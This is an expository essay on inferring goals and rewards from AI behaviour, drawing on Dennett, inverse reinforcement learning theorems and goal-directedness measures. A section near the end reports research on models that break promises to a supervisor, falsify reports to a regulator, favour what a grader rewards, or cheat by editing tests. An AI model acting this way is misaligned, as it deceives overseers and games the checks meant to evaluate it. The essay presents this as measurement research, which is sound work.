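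To predict a system's behaviour using what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, on Dennett's view the system really has beliefs and desires. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether its predictions succeed is an objective matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause action.

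A goal can pass Dennett's test even if another method gives more accurate predictions. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict all human movements from physics. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by phone, they foresee the exact motions of the broker's fingers. But they miss that countless other motions, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Similarly, a complete table of a language model's token probabilities gives the probability of every wording but doesn't show what the different wordings have in common.

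Attributing a goal to the model might help us predict which answer it will give, however someone phrases the question, even if we can't predict the exact words. Dennett points out that we can be confident a politician will side with the unions without knowing the wording of the speech.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, stated the requirement more precisely. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to list. If the dots form regular stripes with nine dots out of place, a short rule for the stripes plus about ten bits to locate each exception takes far fewer bits in total.

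A full description of the log-probability reward, λ log π, has to include a description of π, the whole policy. The formula is short only because it leaves that description out. Dennett discussed a similar trick, in which we name each picture and send only the name. The system would need names for all possible pictures of 900 dots, so in the worst case a name would be as long as the list of dots.

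### Preferring short rewards

This suggests we can repair the argument from soft-optimality by asking whether a short reward fits, rather than whether some reward fits.

Imagine a robot in a maze of 10,000 squares, for which we have a map. A table of the robot's preferred direction in each square takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits. Now suppose that the robot always prefers the shortest route to one particular square. We can then replace the table with a program that finds shortest routes, which might take 2,000 bits, and the location of the target square, which takes 14. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else, and the program is a planner that would work equally well for any other target. (Both descriptions need a few more bits to specify how often the robot makes mistakes.)

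This is informative because most tables have no such description. There are only 10,000 possible targets but about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible tables, so a table chosen at random would almost certainly not lead the robot to a single square by the shortest routes. A common way to formalize Occam's razor is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each additional bit in its description. The short description would then start out 2¹⁷⁹⁸⁶ times as probable as the table, and both fit the robot's behaviour equally well.

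The log-probability reward never produces such a saving because any program that predicts behaviour from it must already contain the policy, as we saw in the previous section.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 128 billion bits to write down. It would be a remarkable discovery if a reward of a few thousand bits and a general-purpose planner could reproduce the model's choices across a wide range of prompts, and the theorem gives us no reason to expect this.

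### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a Bayesian test. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the reward it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". They suggest that AlphaGo's move-choosing network is easier to describe as an agent, even without search, because the goal of winning at Go is much simpler to state than the network's enormous list of weights.

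The test starts with a probability of ½ for each kind of description. If M_d is the average probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, weighted by their priors, and M_g is the same average for the agent hypotheses, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The experimenters tried this on a triangle that they steered around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in the square ahead, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and it usually took a best move but occasionally made mistakes. The test averaged over the possible error rates for both devices and agents.

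The table shows minus the natural logarithm of M_d and M_g for six paths, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Along the walls, turning when blocked | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
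| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85, giving odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the result still favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The random moves fitted neither description well. A uniform choice among four moves would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

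For the path that changed direction, the agent hypotheses allowed occasional switches of goal. Without these switches, the agent score was 92.14, and the test would have favoured a device. So the verdict can depend on how much freedom the observer allows in choosing goals. If agents could pursue any log-probability reward, they could match the behaviour of every device.

The result depends just as much on the limits placed on the devices. These devices couldn't respond to their position on the grid, so they couldn't turn at one empty square and go straight at another that they entered in the same direction. A device with a map might have predicted the route to the magenta balloon well. The only goals in the experiment were the balloons, so it didn't compare the wall-following rule with the goal of avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and describe the result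 as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

They also consider allowing every computable device, with a prior that halves for each additional bit of program length. But then a device's program can include a planner, so any agent's description can be turned into a device's by adding a fixed number of bits. In the maze example this is about 2,000 bits, the length of the route-finding program. The evidence for an agent over a device can't exceed that amount, however large the maze.

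A prior that also penalizes running time weakens the limit. But the penalty doesn't count the time needed to solve the planning problem in each agent hypothesis, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing the length of the reward more heavily to compensate.

### Many planners for one policy

In these experiments, the observer knew how an agent would pursue its goal, except for its error rate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI system without this knowledge could work out what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour.

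If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy. Someone who always buys tea may want tea and choose well, want to avoid tea and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and buy tea by reflex. We avoid this problem in the soft-optimal reading only by assuming that the planner is soft-optimal.

One might hope that simplicity would pick out the right pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three "degenerate" pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

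- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, much as in Shah's argument;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward multiplied by −1.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose we have the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits a person's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so each degenerate pair is almost as simple as the simplest pair. We can also reverse the reward in any pair and make the planner undo the reversal. The result is about as simple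 as the original, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who seeks money from someone who hates money and is very bad at avoiding it.

These results hold for any reasonable programming language, meaning one in which short programs can carry out such steps. Someone could design a language that gave the right pair the shortest possible description, but they would be assuming in advance which pair is right.

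Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would regard as correct is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strong each human bias is. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so the correct pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

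The simplicity argument still fails if we also penalize running time, because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. More observation doesn't help either, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

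### Whether there is a goal, and which one

Armstrong and Mindermann compare planner-reward pairs that all produce the same policy. The compression test instead compares the length of such a pair with that of a direct description, such as a table, so their result doesn't affect it. The robot's policy in the maze is soft, but the argument also applies to its preferred directions. A planner that ignores the reward and outputs these directions still needs a program for them, and the short program we found works out routes to a particular square. That program is still about 2,000 bits long, not 20,000, even though we no longer call part of it a reward.

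Whether this shows that the robot has a goal depends on what we mean by a goal. On Dennett's view it does, if treating the robot as heading for that square predicts its moves with much less effort than the alternatives. On Fodor's view it doesn't, because the robot might just contain the 20,000-bit table. The compression would then show that something had selected the moves for where they lead, but that could have been the robot's designer. Dennett similarly says of rules of thought that selection can produce behaviour that follows a rule without the rule being represented anywhere, just as a bird's wing has a good aerodynamic shape without representing any principles of aerodynamics.

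Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a much more serious problem for attempts to identify which goal a system has. We can counter it by fixing the planner beforehand and using the same one for many systems. If we already have the route-finding program, specifying the robot's target takes 14 bits. Specifying a reward of 1 for whatever the robot does takes many more, because the reward has to include another way of computing the robot's moves. But fixing the planner is a normative assumption of the kind they say we need. That assumption seems reasonable for a robot that rarely makes mistakes, but much less reasonable for people.

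Even with a good planner, similar goals can be hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. A preference for short descriptions would favour the less specific goal, but only by a few bits, and that choice might be wrong. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person can be equally reliable over the long run while differing on important cases. On his view, there may be no further fact about which one is correct.

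Inferring a reward from behavior is even harder when the agent's beliefs are unknown. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Her call is rational under two exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win the money and be judging by the cards, which make her the likely winner. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand.

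Smith and colleagues see the same difficulty in language models, where we have to infer both beliefs and goals. When a model contradicts something it wrote in another conversation, it may be trying to deceive the user, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes.

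## Which restrictions would make the claim testable?

The claim that a policy is soft-optimal becomes testable once we limit which rewards count, because some policies may then fit none of them. We could, for example, require the reward to depend only on outcomes, to depend on only one feature of the outcome, or to stay the same when the environment changes. Preferring rewards with short descriptions only makes some rewards less plausible than others, without ruling any out. The effect of a restriction depends on the setting, since one that excludes most policies in a maze may exclude none in text generation.

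### Rewards for outcomes only

Shah's utility function and the log-probability reward both assign value to each action as the agent takes it. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth considers the case where only the final state has value. The process is deterministic and lasts a fixed number of steps, and there is no entropy bonus. Suppose that every state is reachable from every other in one step, and that the policy is always to stay put. If this policy is optimal, any state x must be worth at least as much as any other state y, because an agent in x could have moved to y. By the same argument, y must be worth at least as much as x. Staying put is therefore optimal only if all final states are equally good.

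The general theorem works the same way. If a policy ends in final state x when it could have ended in y, and elsewhere ends in y when it could have ended in x, then x and y must have the same value. If such equalities link all the final states, directly or through other states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care where it ends up. Every other policy is optimal for some agent that does care. The result extends to agents that are only roughly optimal, but the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.

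With an entropy bonus, the restriction excludes even more policies. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms at each of ten steps, and the reward depends only on the room it ends in. Choosing the left room then has the same value from either room, so a soft-optimal robot must choose it with the same probability from both. A robot that stays where it is with probability 0.9 chooses the left room 90% of the time from the left and 10% of the time from the right, so no reward for the final room makes its policy soft-optimal. That includes a constant reward, under which a soft-optimal robot would choose each room half the time at every step.

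Wentworth stresses that the theorem assumes no rewards along the way. With such rewards, as in Shah's construction, any policy can be optimal. Wentworth compares this to electric fields. Any field is possible if charges can be anywhere, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, fields obey strict equations. Similarly, utility maximization constrains the behavior of agents that steer things far from their own actions in time or space.

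In text generation, however, the restriction excludes nothing. The theorem needs states from which the agent could reach the same outcomes, and a language model never meets two of these on different paths. The only way to write BA is to write B and then A, and a model that has started with A can no longer write any text that starts with B. We can therefore give no reward until the text ends and then a reward of λ log p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability of writing the full response y. Working backward, the soft value of a partial text s is

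V(s) = λ log Σ p(y) = λ log P(s),

where the sum runs over all responses that begin with s, and P(s) is the probability that the model's response begins with s. The soft-optimal probability of the next token a is then P(sa)/P(s), which is the model's own probability.

For the two-token model that starts with A 80% of the time, the final rewards at λ = 1 are −0.916 for AA, −0.916 for AB, −1.715 for BA and −3.912 for BB. The soft values are −0.223 after A and −1.609 after B, so the model again starts with A with probability 0.8. These final rewards are the log-probability reward with a shaping term that moves all the reward to the end. We can therefore describe the same model as optimizing only its next token or only the finished text.

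A commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that we can recast any short-sighted maximizer as a far-sighted one unless we restrict which outcomes count. Wentworth replied that the theorem needs only a notion of space and time. That isn't enough for text, because the finished text, however distant, records every action.

Two similar restrictions don't make the claim testable for language models, for the same reason. The first lets the reward depend only on the state the agent arrives in. The robot that tends to stay in its room would fail this test too, but a language model can't, because its next state is the old text plus the new token. The second requires the reward to be the same function at every step of a process with a fixed length. Cao and colleagues prove that if the agent's possible paths are varied enough, at most one such reward fits a policy, apart from an added constant, and there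 may be none. But a partial text shows how many tokens the model has written, so a single function of the text can still reward each step differently.

### Rewards for a chosen feature of the outcome

For text, the restriction starts to exclude models once the reward can depend on only part of what the model wrote. Without discounting, a soft-optimal policy must give equal probability to two texts with the same total reward. If the reward depends only on the number of Bs, the two-token model should therefore write AB as often as BA. It writes AB 40% of the time and BA 18%, so it is not soft-optimal for any such reward.

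No real system will fit a simple reward exactly, so it is more useful to ask how close the best reward comes. MacDermott and colleagues measure this with what they call maximum entropy goal-directedness:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for a given reward with rationality parameter β = 1/λ, and n is the number of actions. The expectation is over the states and actions of the observed policy π. The maximum is over β and, if we don't know the reward, over all the rewards we are willing to consider. The score measures how much better the best soft-optimal policy predicts the behaviour than random choice.

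For the mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference is the earlier score of 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

To find the best β for a known reward, we raise β while the observed agent earns more than the soft-optimal one and lower it while the observed agent earns less, until both earn the same on average. Fitting β makes the score independent of the units of reward. Without this step, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem more strongly directed towards a reward of +2 or −2 than towards a reward of +1 or −1. MacDermott and colleagues also allow negative values of β, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too. They mention that one could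 give such a mouse a negative score instead.

If we put no limit on the rewards, the score no longer tells us anything about goals. By the theorem, some reward has the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy, and no other prediction of a policy does better on average than the policy itself. The score is then

E[ Σ ( log n − H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

which is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform choice. A model that almost always wrote the same meaningless string would score close to the maximum, and we could usually raise a model's score just by turning down its sampling temperature. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

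The table shows how restricting what the reward may depend on changes the two-token model's score. The maximum score for two choices between two tokens is 1.39.

| The reward may depend on | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.27 |
| The number of Bs | 0.22 |
| The first token | 0.19 |
| The last token | 0.01 |

The hypothesis that this model aims for a particular last token does hardly better than chance. The same test would give a much better score, 0.49, for a model that chose its first token by coin toss and then wrote B 95% of the time.

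A more detailed target can never lower the score, because any reward that can be computed from the number of Bs, for instance, can also be computed from the whole text. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about targets at different distances. If the agent can influence a later variable only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier variable is at least as high as its score for the later one. They write that an agent directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". Moving the target closer to the agent's actions therefore tends to raise the score, but makes a high score less informative.

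They tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners, and with probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They scored policies on this reward and also on the best reward a small neural network could find that depended only on the agent's square.

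In one experiment they mixed between 10% and 90% random moves into the agent's policy, and both scores fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose. This only weakly supports the measure, since the unrestricted score would have fallen too. Their other experiment is more informative. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell, because many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing that reward. The score for the best reward the network could find stayed higher. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted their moves better than the true reward did. An optimal policy makes few random moves whatever the size of the goal, so the unrestricted score would probably have changed little.

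Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the measure would make us call everything goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence, since random behaviour is then as good as any other. Their examples include a stone that can't move towards the cheese and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. The score in such cases is zero, because the reward doesn't help predict the choice. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a score of zero only means that the behaviour provides no evidence.

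The score in the example of the mouse and the black hole also depends on how we describe the outcome. If the target also includes which side the mouse came from, the score can be positive. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If every trial contains one piece of yellow cheese, rewards for cheese and for yellow things get the same score, however many trials we run. To separate them, we would have to offer the mouse white cheese, or something yellow that it can't eat.

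In another of their examples, two mice each take the other's decisions into account, and computing what both should do can quickly become intractable. Treating one mouse's behaviour as part of the other's environment makes the score well defined, but the score may change if the first mouse is replaced or behaves differently. Even if such a score only describes how well a model fits a system, as Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, the test is still informative, because a policy can score badly once we have chosen the target, the environment and the permitted rewards.

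### One reward for several environments

A reward that fits a policy in one environment may fail in another, so we can require the same reward to explain both. Suppose two agents have the same reward and temperature but different discounts or transition rules, and we know their policies, π₁ and π₂. Each policy determines the reward up to a free number per state. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

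λ log( π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s) ) = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s')] − v₁(s) + γ₁ E₁[v₁(s')]

for every state and action, where v₁ and v₂ are the unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments are different enough, either these equations have no solution or the reward is unique up to an added constant. "Different enough" means that apart from constants, no shaping term in one environment equals a shaping term in the other.

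With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and only 20 unknowns. A pair of policies contains 60 independent probabilities. A reward consists of 40 numbers, but adding the same constant to all of them changes neither policy, so only 39 dimensions matter. Pairs with a common reward therefore form a 39-dimensional family in a 60-dimensional space, and two policies chosen at random will almost certainly not share a reward. The claim that one reward explains both agents is therefore restrictive. But it can be hard to check in practice, because small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward when the environments are too similar.

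We can apply this to the two rewards that fit the two-token model, the log-probability reward and the one with a soft value of 5 after B. Suppose that writing B first now ends the text. Under the log-probability reward, nothing of value followed B anyway, so the model should still write B 20% of the time. Under the other reward, the model still pays 6.609 for writing B but never reaches the state worth 5. The predicted frequency of B is then

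exp(−6.609) / ( exp(−6.609) + exp(−0.223) ) = 0.0017,

or 0.17%. By observing the model in the new environment, we can tell which of the two rewards is wrong.

The new frequency of B alone, however, can't refute the claim that some reward fits both environments, because any frequency between 0 and 1 matches some soft value after B. A frequency of 65%, for example, would imply a value of about −2. We need further observations to test the claim. Suppose the model writes B 0.17% of the time when B ends the text, and 20% of the time when A ends the text instead. These frequencies imply soft values of 5 after B and 0 after A. If an editing program then replaces an initial B with A half the time, a single reward can fit all these environments only if the model writes B 2% of the time.

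The test also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and the action. If it may also depend on the next state, we can write the shaping term as v(s) − γv(s'), where s' is the state that actually follows. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding such a term leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under any transition rule. In our example, the extra penalty of 5 would then apply only if the model reached the state after B. When B ends the text, the penalty disappears, and we would predict 20% under either reward.

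### What if the model can tell which environment it is in?

This test is harder to apply to a language model than it looks. If we stop the text after an initial B but leave the prompt unchanged, the model still writes B 20% of the time. The log-probability reward correctly predicts this, and would do the same for any other hidden change, because all soft values are zero under this reward, whatever the transition rule. A policy that never reacts to changes in its environment therefore always passes the test, with its own log-probability reward as the common reward.

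If we instead mention the change in the prompt, the model might write B less often. But the prompt is part of the state, so a reward that can depend on the whole text can take different values with and without the notice. The log-probability reward does this, so it fits the model's behaviour in both cases. The same problem arises for a robot that can see which maze it is in, if its reward may depend on what it sees.

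For the test to work, we have to assume that some rewards are the same with and without the notice. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord use such restrictions to narrow down the discount factor, by looking for something that changes a person's prospects but not how much the person values an option now.

One of their examples is drug insurance in the United States. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of additional costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then all costs up to $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looked ahead would cut back earlier if the threshold was close and the year nearly over. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription has the same immediate value at two totals below the threshold. If patients buy less at the higher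 total, the difference must then come from concern about the future.

They also construct a labour market in which women decide each period whether to work. Novices and learners get the same immediate utility from working, −0.5, while seasoned workers get 0.5. Working tends to raise a woman's experience, and not working tends to lower it. With a discount factor of 0.8, novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%, because learners are closer to becoming seasoned and can lose experience if they don't work. Women who ignored the future would work equally often in both groups. An economist who saw only these choices, and assumed that novices and learners get the same utility from working, would find that 0.8 is the only discount factor that fits.

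Other cases don't yield a single discount factor. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, though a further restriction may rule one out. In another, no discount factor fits, so the economist can reject the model, but the failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. A false restriction can also fit by chance, and then the data won't reveal the mistake.

For a language model, the corresponding assumption would be that a notice about consequences changes what the model expects but not how much it values each response. This is often doubtful. For example, a notice that mentions the letter B might make the model write B more often just because the letter appeared in the prompt.

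### Changing beliefs instead of prompts

We can leave the prompt unchanged and change the model's beliefs by training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) to find out whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs in training. Graders usually reward what developers want, so in ordinary use a model that serves the grader looks the same as one that serves its developers.

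The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts, about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same coding tasks and computed

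gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where each rate is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users. The documents describe only what the grader and the users want, and never how AI models behave, so that the copies can't simply imitate an example.

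Both copies receive the same prompts in the same environment, and each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, so if the copies behave differently, no single reward for text can fit both. A desire to satisfy the grader could explain both, given what each copy believes about the grader. With this explanation, we can also predict the direction of the difference before seeing their answers.

The team first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, which didn't work. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using them. Teaching the model that two parties want opposite things removes this ambiguity. Stating the preferences in the prompt can also produce striking results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account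 by the same team, a user asks for a random odd number in a prompt that also contains a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. But models may disbelieve such notes or recognize them as tests. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. The results on three other sets of tasks mostly matched the training too, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suggest that this version had learned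 its preference less firmly, and that the original model already favoured the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader over training. When the documents set users, leadership and European law against each other, the gaps between them changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

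The largest effect was on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
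| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Differences in log-odds correspond to differences in soft value, measured in units of the temperature. If we read the model as soft-optimal, swapping the beliefs changed the relative value of breaking the promise about six times as much at the late checkpoint as at the early one. The pattern was similar in another task, where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

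Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had given training on coding tasks that led them to cheat by editing the tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points in the ordinary version to 15 in the cheating one. Redwood already had the separate impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less strongly.

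These experiments test a claim that could have failed, and the evidence for it is much weaker at the early o3 checkpoint. They support the conclusion that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, but they don't show why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being modified, and the method deliberately counts both as reward-seeking.

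The results also assume that the fine-tuning changed the intended beliefs without changing the model in other relevant ways. The researchers didn't broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated prompts. Small differences between the sets of documents could favour one party, though this wouldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints that received the same documents. That trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. A gap near zero in a new model would be hard to interpret. The model might not care about the grader, or it might not have absorbed the new belief, since the team had to revise the documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably.

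## Does the reading show that a network computes values or searches?

Even if a reward predicted a system's behaviour in every environment, we could not infer from it how the system chooses its actions. For example, a tree-search program can play noughts and crosses against a known opponent by following every line of play to the end, calculating the soft Q-value of each move and sampling from a softmax over those values. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so we can run the program once on each and store its move probabilities in a lookup table. We can also train a feed-forward network, which passes the position through a fixed series of layers, to give the same probabilities.

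The program, the table and the network are then soft-optimal for exactly the same rewards. Their logits don't distinguish them either, because the table can store those too. A behavioural measure like that of MacDermott and colleagues would give all three the same score. But we know that the tree-search program examines future positions when it chooses a move, while the table only retrieves a number. The network might do either, or something else. A search did produce the table's entries, but it ended before the game began, just as the search that produced the bottle cap took place in its designer's head.

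We can tell the program and the table apart by how much of each we must change when the rules change. Suppose three in a row now loses. To play well under the new rule, we would need to edit only one line of the tree-search program, but we would have to replace most of the table.

A language model can't be a complete lookup table, because there are far too many possible texts for a network of its size to store. This argument doesn't depend on the softmax, and it leaves many possible mechanisms besides search. The bigram model, for example, needs only a modest table and computes nothing about what comes after the next word.

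### How next-token probabilities look ahead

The best argument for reading more into the logits comes from Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, as most language models do. An energy-based model gives each complete response y a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), so it weighs whole texts against each other. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two correspond one to one. If the score of a text is the sum of a reward r(s,a) for each token, the matching next-token model has the logits

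q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa),

where V(sa) is zero if a ends the text. This is the soft Bellman equation with λ = 1 and no discounting, and solving it for r gives the logit-to-reward formula we met earlier.

They derive it from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For a partial text s, take every way of finishing it, add up the remaining rewards, and let Z(s) be the sum of the exponentials of these totals. Grouping the terms by next token gives

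Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)) Z(sa).

The correct probability of token a is its share of this sum, exp(r(s,a)) Z(sa)/Z(s). If we write V for log Z and take logarithms, we get the soft Bellman equations. This derivation doesn't assume an agent that wants reward or likes randomness.

Suppose an energy-based model gives the four texts AA, AB, BA and BB the weights 3, 1, 1 and 5, where each weight is exp(R). The texts that start with B have 6 of the total weight of 10, so a matching next-token model must start with B with probability 0.6. If we double the weight of BB, this probability rises to 11/15, or about 0.73, although nothing about the first token itself has changed. Correct next-token probabilities therefore depend on what could come later, because each one is a sum over all the ways the text could continue.

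But a system can get this sum right without computing it. Someone who reads only the first letter of ten texts in the original proportions will find that six start with B, which gives the correct probability of 0.6. The frequencies in the training text already include all the continuations, and next-token training needs only those frequencies.

The proof works in what Blondel and colleagues call function space, where q and r are arrays with one entry for each context and token. It is therefore a theorem about lookup tables, and it also holds for any network that computes the same function. We also can't use it to determine which part of a logit estimates future value, because reward shaping can change the soft values without changing the policy.

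The theorem gives a reason to doubt that a network computes logits from rewards by summing over every continuation. Converting logits to rewards takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the text, but the reverse requires that sum, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A network that gets close to the right probabilities must be using shortcuts. Blondel and colleagues describe q as having a "dual task", since it has to cover both the immediate reward and the value of everything that might follow, using only the text so far. This makes it plausible that a good network represents something about the future, but we have to look inside the network to find out what.

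They also bound the error when a next-token model only approximates the ideal logits q*. This matters because training with a reward and a penalty for leaving a reference policy has an energy-based model as its ideal result. For texts of at most T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is at most

2T max |q*(s,a) − q(s,a)|,

where the maximum runs over all contexts and tokens. With T = 1,000 and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which would allow the two models' log-probabilities for a text to differ by 20 on average. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1, no logit could be off by more than 0.00005. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle achieve any accuracy we choose, but the proof requires the width of the network to grow with the vocabulary. A table with rounding errors would satisfy the same bound.

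Blondel and colleagues ran experiments on tiny synthetic languages, for which they could compute every sum exactly. They trained one transformer, an energy-based model, to score whole texts and another to predict the next token from only the preceding ones. The two had nearly the same loss throughout training and reached the same minimum. The formula also converted the scores of the best energy-based model into the logits of the next-token model, which confirms that the two models learned the same distribution. Bachmann and Nagarajan had criticized next-token training in 2024 as too short-sighted to teach planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective rewards the right look-ahead, and that any failure must come from not reaching its minimum.

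### What probes can read

Researchers can look for plans inside a network by training probes on its activations. But the network may not use the information a probe can read when it produces its next output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, though the task requires no planning.

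In grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder on 3,000 runs to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't base later guesses on earlier ones. Using activations from just before the model started to reason, the decoder got the first move right in 41.5% of test runs and the first five all right in 7.3%. Random guessing would have achieved 25% and 0.1%, although 0.1% is a low bar because routes often continue in the same direction. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the decoder got the first move right in 66.5% of test runs but did worse on sequences of five or more.

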